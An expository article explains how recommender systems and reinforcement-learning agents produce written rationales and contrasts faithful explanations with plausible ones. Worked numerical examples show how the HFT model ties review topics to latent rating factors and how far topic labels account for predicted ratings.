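# Written explanations of decisions by recommender systems and reinforcement-learning agents

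## Decisions, reasons and the difference between faithful and plausible

Recommender systems and reinforcement-learning agents are programs that learn to make decisions. A recommender system predicts which products a person will like. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error how to act, for instance in a video game. Some of these programs display a written reason alongside the decision. Researchers have found several different ways to produce these reasons, and in some of them the text is only weakly related to the calculation that led to the decision.

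Suppose an online shop recommends a stout to a customer and adds, "You'll like this one for its roasted, chocolatey taste." Now suppose a program playing *Mario Bros.* makes Mario jump as an enemy approaches, and the text "I jumped because the enemy was about to hit me" appears. Both explanations sound like something a helpful person would say. Both programs did arithmetic before producing them, and nobody can judge the explanations without knowing roughly how that arithmetic works.

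### What the two programs calculate

The shop's program could be a latent-factor recommender, the standard design from which McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *Hidden Factors and Hidden Topics*, start. It predicts the rating that user u would give to item i:

rec(u, i) = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ · γᵢ

Here α is a starting level common to all predictions, roughly the average rating in the shop. The user bias βᵤ measures how generous or harsh this customer tends to be, and the item bias βᵢ measures how far ratings of this beer are above or below the rest. γᵤ and γᵢ are short lists of numbers called latent factors. We can think of γᵢ as the beer's properties and γᵤ as the customer's taste for them. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

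With invented numbers, let α be 3.8, the customer's bias −0.3 and the stout's bias 0.4. Let the customer's factors be 0.9 and −0.5, and the stout's 0.8 and 0.2. The match between the two lists is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, so the predicted rating is 3.8 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.62 = 4.52.

During training, the program adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large factors. No one specifies what the first factor should stand for. It may end up separating dark beers from light ones, or it may track something we have no word for. When a customer has few ratings, the penalty pushes that customer's factors towards zero, so the prediction relies mostly on the starting level and the biases.

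The word "chocolatey" occurs nowhere in this calculation, so it has to come from another source, such as customers' reviews. A topic model is one way to get words out of reviews. It finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts. In Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a well-known topic model, a person chooses the number of topics, and the program assigns every word in the collection to one of them. It then goes through the collection repeatedly and draws a new topic for each word at random, with better odds for topics that are already common in that text and in which that word is common. This produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary under each topic, and a topic distribution for each text, meaning the share of its words that belongs to each topic.

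If all the reviews of a stout are treated as one text, a topic model might assign seven tenths of it to one topic and the rest to others. The model doesn't name the topics, so people read the leading words in each and choose a label. McAuley and Leskovec, for example, labelled a group containing "chocolate", "coffee", "roasted" and "stout" as dark beers. Their model, HFT (Hidden Factors as Topics), also makes an item's latent factors determine its topic distribution.

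The Mario program works with different quantities, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example where the enemy is relative to Mario and whether Mario can jump. An action is one of the available moves. After each action, the game returns a new state and a reward, a number that might be positive for a coin and negative for an injury. The policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and the agent tries to learn a policy that maximizes total reward.

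Many agents do this with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, the agent updates this estimate after every move. It multiplies the highest Q-value in the new state by a discount slightly below 1, because that reward lies in the future, and adds the reward it has just received. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards this sum. If the old estimate is 10, the reward 5, the highest next Q-value 20 and the discount 0.95, the sum is 5 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. Moving a tenth of the way towards 24 raises the estimate to 11.4.

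Once trained, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. If jumping has a Q-value of 12, standing still −3 and walking right −40, Mario jumps. The 12 combines everything that jumping in this situation has led to, including enemies avoided, coins collected and ground covered, and the agent keeps no record of which mattered most. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) note in *Rationalization* that one could explain such a choice by stating that "the action had the highest Q value given this state". This explanation is accurate, but an ordinary player would learn almost nothing from it.

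### Faithful, plausible and factually consistent

A rationale is a sentence that gives a reason for a decision, whether or not the decision was made for that reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often conflate when they call a rationale good. A rationale is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it correctly reports what in the computation led to the decision.

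A customer who joined the beer shop last week has rated two beers. Her latent factors are still close to zero, so the program predicts about 4.2 for the stout, nearly all of it from the starting level and the stout's bias. It recommends the stout because other people rate it highly. The rationale "because you like roasted, chocolatey beers" may well please her, and she may even like them, but that isn't why the program recommended the stout. The rationale "an item bias of 0.4 raised your predicted rating" is faithful but will persuade almost no one in a shop. Faithfulness and plausibility needn't conflict, since "other customers rate this well above average" does reasonably well on both.

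*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be correct about the world and still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the right answer by a different route from the one the explanation describes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the prediction was correct or the interpretation faithful.

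The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one matters little in a beer shop. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right can't establish whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and make better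 decisions, though the highlights would show nothing about how the program reached its answers. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through indirect tests whose results vary with the task and the model.

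Recommender research has added a third property, factual consistency, which is agreement between what an explanation says and the evidence about the item and the user. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) give a sample sentence telling a guest that a hotel will suit them "because it has a well-equipped gym" and they care about exercise. The sentence is factually consistent if the hotel has such a gym and the guest's past reviews suggest an interest in exercise. But "because" also implies that the gym and the interest in exercise led to the recommendation, and checking these facts cannot confirm that. Sani and colleagues offer the sentence as an example of a faithful explanation, which it can be only if the recommender really did work that way.

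Fluent explanations can be factually unreliable. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) tested six systems on Amazon products and checked each statement in the explanations against the customer's own review. Average precision, roughly the share of generated statements that the review supported, ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%. The same texts scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. Precision somewhat understates accuracy, because a statement that is true of the product gets no credit if the reviewer never mentioned it. Even so, the precision figures are far too low to treat the similarity scores as a sign of accuracy.

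An explanation can also describe an item accurately but give a reason that doesn't suit the user. In *Beyond Factual Correctness*, Wang and Liu (2026) describe a viewer of light, comforting films who is recommended a prison drama with praise for its realistic portrayal of suffering. The description is accurate, but this viewer has always avoided films about suffering. Wang and Liu want systems to select reasons that fit the user's preferences, which should make explanations more convincing but could also make them less faithful. If the recommender had misjudged the viewer's taste and picked the drama because it portrays suffering, the original explanation would be faithful, and one that praised the film's themes of hope and redemption would hide the mistake.

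The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use large language models, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale for the recommendation, but its automated check compares the attributes an explanation mentions with the item's metadata. This tests factual consistency, so an invented reason would pass as long as the item had the attributes mentioned.

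### Lipton's warning about explanations in words

Much of this worry goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton argued that researchers were using "interpretable" to mean several different things, which he grouped under transparency and post-hoc interpretation. Transparency concerns how a model works, such as whether a person could carry out the whole calculation or whether each part has an intuitive meaning. A person could easily work through the beer formula, at least with two factors, but its parts have little intuitive meaning. Post-hoc interpretations give useful information about a model after the fact and need not show how it reached its output. Lipton included explanations in words in this group, along with pictures of what a model has learned and comparisons with similar cases.

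His basic setup for text explanations uses two models, one to make the prediction and another to write the explanation. He also counted McAuley and Leskovec's work as a text explanation, though not a fully post-hoc one, because the topic model is used in training the recommender.

In a revised version of the paper, Lipton described a game-playing agent with a second model that turns the agent's internal representation of the game into an explanation of strategy. Training makes this second model's sentences resemble explanations that human players gave. He warned that these sentences, however plausible, "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions". Training rewards a sentence for matching what a person said, without checking it against the agent's actual reasons for acting. Some sentences may still be faithful, since the second model receives information about the agent's situation,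 but the training does not ensure this.

Lipton attributed this design to *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), but the agent in that paper takes advice from people and produces no explanations. The system of Ehsan and colleagues fits his description much better, and they acknowledge that its rationales need not reflect the true decision process.

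Lipton wrote that people, too, may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. His example was admissions and hiring, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them could produce similarly misleading ones by accident, and at scale.

### Where language meets the decision

An "explanation in words" can relate to the decision in very different ways. Language can come in at four places.

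Text can shape the representation, the internal numbers the program works from. In HFT, review text helps determine the latent factors during training, so the words have some influence on the predicted ratings. This influence doesn't establish how well a topic label explains any particular rating.

More often, a system generates the language alongside the decision or afterwards. Recommenders that write in the style of customer reviews do this, as do agents that talk like human players. Sani and colleagues object that review-style explanations confuse a customer's opinion with the system's reasoning. Their method first calculates attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to the model's output, and then has a language model write the sentence from them. Whether such text is faithful depends on what it is generated from.

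Language can also be used to train an agent. A person tells Krening and colleagues' agent to jump on enemies, and the advice shapes its early behaviour. The agent produces no rationale that could be faithful or unfaithful.

Finally, language can be a step in the decision itself. Saulières lists agents with two-level policies, in which one level chooses among sub-tasks, the other carries them out, and natural-language descriptions represent the policy at one of these levels. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that Lyu and colleagues proposed a related method for language models, which converts the model's explanation into a chain of symbolic steps and has a deterministic solver work out the answer from them. This guarantees that the answer follows from the stated steps, whereas an explanation written afterwards comes with no such guarantee. The method doesn't explain why the model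 wrote those steps and not others, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test even a supposedly interpretable-by-design system before anyone relies on it.

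## How review topics are tied to a recommender's hidden factors

HFT uses the same latent factors to predict an item's ratings and which words appear in its reviews. In a 2015 UC San Diego lecture, *Combining models of ratings and reviews*, McAuley gave two reasons for doing this. Estimating the factors takes many ratings, but a few reviews might be enough. Factors learned from ratings alone also have no interpretation, and text might supply one.

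### From factors to topic shares

A topic model gives each document one topic distribution. In the main version of HFT, McAuley and Leskovec treated all the reviews of an item as one document, rather than using single reviews or pooling each user's reviews, because they expected reviewers to write more about the product than about their own tastes. Each item i therefore has one topic distribution, θᵢ, and one list of factors, γᵢ. HFT pairs the first factor with the first topic, the second with the second, and so on, so the number of factors must equal the number of topics, K.

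The simplest link would be to set θᵢ equal to γᵢ, but topic shares must be positive and add up to one, while a factor can be any number. If the factors had to obey the rule for shares, no item could have a negative factor, and raising one factor would always mean lowering another. The rating formula would lose much of its flexibility. If the shares could take any value, they would stop being probabilities, and the topic model needs probabilities to draw a topic for each word. McAuley and Leskovec therefore convert one into the other:

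θᵢₖ = exp(κγᵢₖ) / Σₖ′ exp(κγᵢₖ′)

The exponential function makes every entry positive, and dividing by the sum over all K topics makes the entries add up to one. The order stays the same, so an item's largest factor becomes its largest topic share.

The number κ controls how strongly differences between an item's factors affect the topic shares in its reviews. For example, a porter, which is a dark beer, might have factors 1 and −1, with dark beers as the first topic and pale ales as the second. With κ = 1, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the topic shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. With κ = 0.1 they would be 0.55 and 0.45, and with κ = 3 the dark-beer share would be above 0.99. κ should therefore be small for a site where reviewers discuss all the topics about evenly and large for one where they discuss only an item's main topic. The program learns κ along with its other parameters.

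The same two factors go into the rating formula. For a customer with factors 0.3 and −0.9, and with a starting level and biases that add up to 3.6, the predicted rating is

3.6 + (0.3 × 1) + (−0.9 × −1) = 4.8,

with 0.9 of the extra 1.2 coming from the second factor. No review text enters this sum. As McAuley and Leskovec point out in their slides, the customer hasn't reviewed the beer yet, so text can only help during training.

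The program stores the factors and works out the shares from them. It couldn't work out the factors from the shares, because the shares depend only on the differences between factors. A beer with factors 2 and 0 would have the same shares as the porter, 0.88 and 0.12, but this customer's predicted rating for it would be 4.2.

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2018) argue in *Aspect-Aware Latent Factor Model* that pairing topics and factors one-to-one limits how well a model can fit either the reviews or the ratings. Their model places a layer of aspects, such as a restaurant's food or ambience, between topics and factors, so there can be different numbers of topics and factors. McAuley and Leskovec had themselves suggested adding some factors with no link to the text, since reviewers may not mention everything that affects their ratings.

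### One objective for ratings and words

Training minimises a single quantity:

f = Σ (rec(u, i) − rᵤᵢ)² − μℓ

The sum runs over all ratings in the training data, and rᵤᵢ is the rating that user u gave item i. The second part, ℓ, is the log-likelihood of the reviews, which measures how probable their words are under the topic model. The weight μ sets how much the words count relative to the ratings.

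The probability of each word in a review is the share of the word's topic in that item's reviews multiplied by the probability of the word within that topic. ℓ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the words. Suppose "roasted" has a probability of 0.02 in the dark-beer topic, which has a share of 0.88 in the porter's reviews. Each time the word appears in one of those reviews, it adds log(0.88 × 0.02), or −4.04, to ℓ. If the porter's two factors were equal, each topic's share would be 0.5 and the word would add log(0.5 × 0.02), or −4.61. Reviews full of dark-beer words therefore give a higher ℓ when the beer's first factor is larger than its second.

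An ordinary recommender penalises large factors with a term called a regulariser, but this shrinks the factors of every rarely rated item, whatever the item is like. McAuley and Leskovec replace the regulariser with a term, ℓ, that pushes the factors towards values that fit the reviews.

The derivative of ℓ shows how strong this push is. For factor k of item i, it equals

κ(nᵢₖ − Nᵢθᵢₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of words in the item's reviews and nᵢₖ is the number of them currently assigned to topic k. The text raises a factor whenever its topic has more words than the present share predicts. Imagine that the porter is new and has a single review of 90 words, about the Amazon average, with 80 words in the dark-beer topic and 10 in the other. If both factors start at zero and κ is 1, the shares predict 45 words each. The text pushes the first factor up and the second down until the shares match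 the counts, at about 1.04 and −1.04. The one rating that came with the review adds only a single squared error to f.

An ordinary recommender would leave both factors near zero and predict roughly 3.6 for our customer. HFT, which also uses the review text, would predict about 4.85. This is an improvement only if beers whose reviews use similar words appeal to the same people, which has to be tested on data.

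When each document is the set of one item's reviews, ℓ doesn't contain the users' factors, so the text doesn't directly help estimate the factors of a user with few ratings. Cornac (2018), an open-source collection of recommenders, includes a version of HFT that keeps a small penalty on both users' and items' factors in addition to the text term.

### Fitting the model

Training has to find the biases, factors, word probabilities and κ, which are numbers that a program can adjust gradually. It also has to find each word's topic, which can't be adjusted gradually because a word belongs to exactly one topic. McAuley and Leskovec therefore alternate between two steps.

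In the first step, the program holds every word's topic fixed and adjusts all the numbers together to reduce f. It uses L-BFGS, a standard method that chooses each step using the slope of f and an estimate of its curvature from recent steps. The word probabilities in each topic must add up to one, so the program fits an unrestricted score ψ for each word in each topic and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula it uses for topic shares.

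In the second step, the program holds the numbers fixed and redraws each word's topic, much as Latent Dirichlet Allocation does. The chance of drawing topic k is proportional to the topic's share for that item times the word's probability under that topic. Suppose "citrus" has a probability of 0.001 in the dark-beer topic and 0.02 in the pale-ale topic. When "citrus" appears in a review of the porter, the two products are 0.88 × 0.001 = 0.00088 and 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.0024, so the word goes to the pale-ale topic about 73% of the time, even though the dark-beer topic has the larger share for the porter.

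Latent Dirichlet Allocation estimates an item's topic shares from text alone, whereas HFT derives them from the item's factors, which the ratings help set. The ratings therefore influence which words are grouped together, and the words influence the predicted ratings.

McAuley and Leskovec ran 2,500 rounds of L-BFGS, redrew the topics after every 50, and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. Fitting the reviews from the website BeerAdvocate took 30 minutes, compared with 11 for an ordinary latent-factor model, and Amazon books took about a day. The procedure can reach different solutions from different random starting points. Across ten starts, the error varied by less than 3% and the topics were similar, though sometimes in a different order.

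### How much the reviews improve the predictions

McAuley and Leskovec collected nearly 42 million reviews of 3 million items by about 10 million users. They divided the reviews into 33 datasets, of which 26 were Amazon product categories and the rest covered beer, wine, pubs, restaurants and other businesses. In each dataset, they trained on 80% of the reviews, up to two million, and split the remainder between validation and testing.

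With K = 5, the average squared error over the 33 datasets was 1.262 for the plain latent-factor model and 1.178 for HFT, a reduction of 6.7%. Always predicting the average rating gave 1.577. McAuley and Leskovec also tested a baseline that first ran Latent Dirichlet Allocation on the reviews, used the resulting topic shares as item factors, and then fitted the remaining parameters to the ratings. This baseline used the same text as HFT, but its error was 1.253, barely lower than the plain model's. This is good evidence that HFT's benefit comes from learning topics and factors together.

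Pooling reviews by user instead of by item gave similar topics and almost the same result, 1.181. McAuley and Leskovec attribute this to people's habits. For example, some users mostly review dark beers, so a dark-beer topic emerges from their reviews as well as from the reviews of dark beers.

The average over 33 datasets overstates HFT's gain, because it gives 28,000 reviews of art supplies the same weight as 12.9 million reviews of books. HFT did worse than the plain model on books, with an error of 1.135 against 1.107. It was also slightly worse on music and about the same on films. These three categories make up two thirds of all the reviews, and weighting each dataset by its size would cut the overall gain to less than 1%.

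Some of the largest gains, around 17% over the plain model, were in clothing and shoes. McAuley and Leskovec suggest that opinions are especially subjective there, and that review text helps to separate a shoe's qualities from its wearer's taste. Another possible explanation is duplicate reviews. SNAP, the Stanford group that hosts the Amazon reviews, warns in *Web data* of potential duplicates, because Amazon merges the reviews of some products. If copies of a review appear in both the training and test data, a model can predict the test rating from the training copy. Consistent with this, the plain model's error was only 0.392 on clothing and 0.273 on shoes, but above 1 in most Amazon categories.

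Almahairi, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering*, reran HFT and the plain model on the same splits of the Amazon data and found no gain from HFT on clothing or shoes. Over all categories, though, HFT had the lower error, 1.143 against 1.289, with large gains on books, films and music. On books, HFT's error was 1.141, close to the original figure, but the plain model's was now 1.272. Almahairi and colleagues caution against comparing scores from different splits. They also fitted the plain model by a different method from McAuley and Leskovec, so part of HFT's advantage may depend on how well researchers fit the plain model.

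The evidence is more consistent for items with few ratings. On their three largest datasets, McAuley and Leskovec found that HFT improved most on the plain model for these items, and on books the plain model matched HFT once ratings were plentiful. *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?* (Sachdeva and McAuley, 2020) compared HFT with nine other models or variants on six Amazon categories and BeerAdvocate. For toys and games, HFT reduced the plain model's error from 1.376 to 1.320, about 4%. When the data included only users and items with at least five reviews each, the reduction was about 0.5%.

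On the full toys data, the plain factor model did no better than a model with biases but no factors. This fits the earlier account of the penalty, since most of these items have too few ratings to move their factors far from zero. HFT also beat several newer neural networks on the full datasets. Those networks extract features from review text given as input, whereas HFT uses the text only to constrain the factors. Sachdeva and McAuley conclude that reviews work better as a regulariser where data are sparse, and that researchers have overstated the benefits of using reviews in general.

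Recommenders that use large language models don't always need reviews either. In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed all review text from the data for several recommenders. A language model fine-tuned to predict ratings did about as well without the reviews, and about as well when the reviews were shuffled among users and items. A language model without fine-tuning generally did better without the reviews. Tan and colleagues didn't test HFT, and these experiments used only users and items with at least five reviews, where Sachdeva and McAuley had found little benefit. Still, a recommender with access to reviews doesn't necessarily rely on them.

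### Making the topics readable

The most probable words in every trained topic are ones like "the", "and" and "it", which don't show what the topic is about. McAuley and Leskovec therefore average each word's score ψ over all K topics to get a background score, and subtract that from the word's score in each topic. Suppose there are two topics, and "the" scores 6.0 in the first and 5.8 in the second. Its background score is 5.9, so its score in the first topic drops to 0.1. If "roasted" scores 2 in the first topic and −2 in the second, its background score is zero and its score in the first topic stays at 2. "Roasted" now ranks far above "the" in the first topic, although reviewers write "the" much more often. The published lists therefore show each topic's most distinctive words, which aren't necessarily its most common ones.

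These are some of the ten leading words in each of the five BeerAdvocate topics, with the labels that McAuley and Leskovec chose:

| Label | Leading words include |
|---|---|
| Pale ales | ipa, pine, grapefruit, citrus, hoppy |
| Lambics (sour Belgian beers) | funk, vinegar, raspberry, tart, barnyard |
| Dark beers | chocolate, coffee, roasted, bourbon, porter |
| Spices | pumpkin, nutmeg, cinnamon, cheap, macro |
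| Wheat beer | wheat, yellow, straw, summer, coriander |

McAuley and Leskovec show every topic for the datasets they present and describe them all as clean and easy to interpret. Most are, but the "spices" list also contains "bud", "water", "corn" and "adjunct", which suggest cheap mass-market lager and have nothing to do with pumpkin ale. With only five topics for tens of thousands of beers, some different kinds of beer have to share a topic. On Yelp, which covers local businesses, one of the ten topics combines massage with yoga, and the one labelled "snacks" includes "hotel", "resort" and "rooms" alongside cupcakes.

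The topics mostly resemble product categories. McAuley and Leskovec's explanation is that people tend to rate products of the same kind similarly and describe them in similar words, so sorting products by kind helps with both parts of the objective. To measure the resemblance, they assigned each Yelp business to its largest factor and found the best match between the resulting groups and Yelp's most common categories. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a group contains most of a category's businesses and few others. With five groups, HFT scored 0.412, the plain factor model 0.166 and Latent Dirichlet Allocation 0.205. With fifty groups, HFT's score fell to 0.199, while the other two were below 0.05.

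The plain model was unlikely to score well in this test. Reversing the sign of its first factor for every user and item leaves all its predictions unchanged but gives many businesses a different largest factor, and nothing in the ratings makes either version more correct. HFT's factors can't be reversed this way because each must also match a vocabulary, which makes them possible to label. Latent Dirichlet Allocation is the fairer comparison, and HFT scored twice as high as it did with five groups. HFT's score was still only 0.412, far from recovering Yelp's categories.

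McAuley and Leskovec also used the topics to look for helpful reviews. They calculated the topic shares of each Yelp review and measured their squared distance from the shares of the business as a whole. With K = 5, reviews with two "useful" votes were on average half as far away as reviews with none, and reviews with ten votes were a third as far. McAuley and Leskovec take this to mean that useful reviews discuss each topic in proportion to its importance. But the comparison doesn't adjust for review length, which could produce the same pattern. A review of a few words can't have balanced topic shares, and readers may prefer longer reviews.

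Keeping topics readable also makes predictions less accurate. In HFT, an item's word probabilities are a mixture of its topics, so a factor cannot suppress particular words that another topic supplies. Almahairi and colleagues built a variant in which each factor can make any word more or less likely, and it reduced the error on the Amazon data from 1.143 to 1.086. It also seemed better at finding similar products. For a tomato soup, its nearest neighbours were other soups, while HFT's were crackers, instant noodles and gummy candy. But the variant's factors need not correspond to topics a person could name.

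HFT produces K lists of words for the whole shop, a set of topic shares for each item and a predicted rating for each customer, but it doesn't write sentences. To tell a customer "you'll like this one for its roasted, chocolatey taste", a shop would have to choose which topic to mention and write the sentence itself, or have another program do so.

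## What a topic label says about a predicted rating and what it leaves out

McAuley and Leskovec wanted HFT's topics to help "justify" ratings, and the model's design gives them a fair claim to this. A beer's factors go into its predicted ratings and also set its topic shares. If training raises the porter's first factor, its dark-beer share goes up, and so does the predicted rating for every customer whose own first factor is positive. A shop could instead fit an ordinary recommender, run a separate topic model on the reviews and print the leading words next to each recommendation. Customers might see the same words, but the topics would play no part in the predictions.

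Zhang (2017) complains in the thesis *Explainable Recommendation* that most shopping sites explain a recommendation only by saying that other customers also bought the product, which is unrelated to how the model chose it. A topic label is more closely tied to the model because it refers to a number that HFT uses, but that number may account for only a small part of a particular rating, as in the porter example from the previous section.

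### The porter's label and the porter's rating

The porter's factors are 1 for dark beers and −1 for pale ales, and 88% of the words in its reviews belong to the dark-beer topic. Our customer's factors are 0.3 and −0.9, and her predicted rating is 4.8. A shop that explained recommendations by an item's largest topic would tell her that she'll like the porter because it's a dark beer.

However, the dark-beer factor adds only 0.3 to her rating. The pale-ale factor adds 0.9 because she dislikes pale ales and the porter is very unlike one, so both values are negative and their product is positive. A more faithful explanation would be "you tend to dislike pale ales, and this isn't one". The shop couldn't get this explanation from the porter's largest topic, because the relevant words, such as "citrus" and "grapefruit", belong to its smallest.

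This may not matter much with two topics, because "dark rather than pale" covers both parts of the sum. It matters more with five, because a beer can be unlike a pale ale by being a lambic, a wheat beer or a stout, and the customer may hardly care about the topic it belongs to.

Beers with the same topic shares can have different predicted ratings. For example, adding 0.5 to both of the porter's factors lowers our customer's predicted rating from 4.8 to 4.5 without changing the shares. In the derivative from the previous section, the text's contributions sum to zero across an item's factors, so the reviews can change the differences between the factors but not their average. That average depends only on the ratings, and no topic word describes it.

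The customer's side of the explanation has the same problem. The main version of HFT links only the items' factors to text, so every customer who looks at the porter gets the same topic shares. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) suggests converting a user's factors into topic shares too, to show which topics the user likes most. For our customer this gives 77% dark beers and 23% pale ales. A second customer with factors 1.2 and 0 would get the same shares, although he loves dark beers and doesn't mind pale ales, while our customer mostly dislikes pale ales.

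If both customers' starting level and biases add up to 3.6, their predicted ratings for the two beers are:

| | Porter (1, −1) | Second beer (1.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First customer (0.3, −0.9) | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Second customer (1.2, 0) | 4.8 | 5.4 |

An explanation based on topic shares would be identical in all four cases. Yet the first customer should prefer the porter and the second customer the other beer. (The 5.4 is above the top of a five-star scale, which nothing in the formula prevents.)

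### The part of the rating with no words

Of the porter's 4.8, 3.6 comes from the starting level and the biases, which have no topics. The starting level and the customer's bias are the same for every beer, so they can't affect which beer ranks first. The item bias can, as it did when the shop recommended the stout to a new customer because other people rated it highly. It can also determine the recommendation for a customer with clear tastes. Suppose a mild brown ale has factors 0.2 and −0.2 and an item bias 1.1 higher than the porter's. Its factors add only 0.24 to our customer's rating, but the total is 4.94, so the shop would recommend it ahead of the porter. About 60% of the words in its reviews would belong to the dark-beer topic, so the shop would still name that topic as the reason.

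The boundary between the biases and the factors isn't fixed. Suppose we add 0.9 to every customer's pale-ale factor and adjust each beer's bias to cancel the effect. Our customer's pale-ale factor becomes 0, and the porter's bias rises by 0.9. Her predicted rating is still 4.8, and the value of HFT's objective doesn't change, because the objective has no penalty on users' factors and the topics depend only on the items' factors. But the 0.9 that she gained from disliking pale ales is now part of the porter's bias, where it looks like general popularity.

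In both versions, she dislikes pale ales more than some other customers do, and by the same amount, but the versions differ on whether she dislikes them at all. A penalty on large factors would select one version by favouring small numbers, but this would be a convention and wouldn't add any information about her. A rationale such as "you dislike pale ales more than most of our customers" is therefore safer than "you dislike pale ales".

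### Kinds of beer and opinions about beer

HFT's topics mostly name kinds of product, as McAuley and Leskovec intended. They contrast these topics with aspects, which are features common to all products of a type, such as a beer's smell and taste. They argue that knowing how much weight people give to smell doesn't explain why one person loves the smell of a beer that another finds terrible. The kind of beer can explain this, since some people like sour beers and others don't. But "dark beer" is a weak reason to give a customer who can already read "porter" on the bottle, because it leaves out whether this porter is good and what is good about it.

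The topic model also does not capture what reviewers think of the things they mention. "Lovely roasted flavour" and "horrible roasted flavour" each add one "roasted" to the count. Opinions affect the factors through the star ratings, which combine everything a reviewer liked and disliked into a single number. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2016) similarly point out in *Learning to Rank Features for Recommendation over Multiple Categories* that one topic can contain several product features, and that a reviewer may praise one and complain about another. Their example is a five-star phone review that praises the screen and criticises the earphone.

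Some later topic models do include opinions. *Explainable Recommendation* describes Wu and Ester's FLAME, which uses reviews to learn each user's opinions of different aspects of hotels and to predict the user's opinion of hotels they haven't visited. FLAME shows the aspects in a word cloud, with larger words for more favourable opinions.

### Influences that reviewers don't mention

McAuley and Leskovec gained little from using more than ten topics, although ordinary latent-factor models often use many more factors. They think this is because a typical review discusses only a few of the influences on a rating. They therefore suggest adding factors that are not linked to the text, but they did not test this.

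These extra factors might improve the predictions, but the topic labels would then account for less of each prediction. If a lager's labelled factors added 0.2 to a rating and its unlabelled factors added 0.9, the best possible topic explanation would cover less than a fifth of the match between lager and customer. A shop could state how much of the match the label covers.

Influences that reviewers don't mention can still affect their ratings. Suppose many customers prefer beers from local breweries but never write about it. Without extra factors, HFT can fit this pattern only through the biases or the factors that have topics. If the local breweries make mostly stouts, the dark-beer factor will partly measure localness, and its label will be slightly wrong. Extra factors could capture this preference instead and make the topic labels more accurate, but the labels would then cover less of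 the prediction.

### Topics for a particular customer and item

Bao, Fang and Zhang (2014), in *TopicMF*, changed the link between factors and topics. Their model gives each review its own topic distribution, which depends on both the reviewer's factors and the item's. They also objected that HFT gives a strongly negative factor a small topic share, when reviewers might discuss that topic a lot, but in a negative mood. TopicMF therefore uses absolute values. In one version, the share of topic k in user i's review of item j is proportional to

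exp(κ|uᵢₖ · vⱼₖ|),

where uᵢₖ and vⱼₖ are the user's and the item's factors, and κ again controls how uneven the shares are. A second version adds the two absolute values, each with its own weight, instead of multiplying them.

For our customer and the porter, the products are 0.3 and 0.9. With κ = 1, the topic shares are 35% for dark beers and 65% for pale ales, so the largest topic now contributes the most to her rating. The shares also differ between customers, and the program can calculate them for a beer the customer hasn't reviewed.

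But absolute values discard the sign. If our customer's pale-ale factor were 0.9 instead of −0.9, the topic shares would be the same, but her predicted rating for the porter would be 3.0 instead of 4.8. A shop would have to look at the factors to know whether the pale-ale topic raised or lowered the predicted rating. The assumption about what people write is also doubtful for topics that name kinds of product. A hotel guest who had bad service will probably write about it, but a porter drinker has little reason to mention that her beer didn't taste of grapefruit.

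Bao and colleagues compared TopicMF with HFT on 22 Amazon categories, using five factors and at most 5,000 items from each category. The average squared error was 1.347 for TopicMF's multiplying version, 1.351 for its adding version and 1.384 for HFT. The multiplying version's error was thus about 3% lower than HFT's. They left the question of how well the topics explain users' ratings to future work.

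### Explicit product features

Other researchers replaced topics with named product features. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014) introduced a model that first extracts features and opinions from reviews. From the phone review above, such a model would extract "screen" paired with praise and "earphone" paired with criticism. It uses these pairs to build two tables, one recording how much attention each user gives each feature and the other how well each item does on it. Both tables have many gaps because nobody reviews everything. The model fills these gaps together with the missing ratings by approximating each table as a product of smaller ones.

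The model recommends items that do well on the features a user cares about, and a template turns this into a sentence such as "you are interested in taste, and this product performs well on taste". Unlike a topic label, the explanation can also be negative, because the model can advise against a product that does badly on one of those features. In online experiments, detailed explanations increased the influence of both kinds of advice on what people bought. This is evidence that people found the explanations persuasive, but doesn't show how well they matched the model's calculation.

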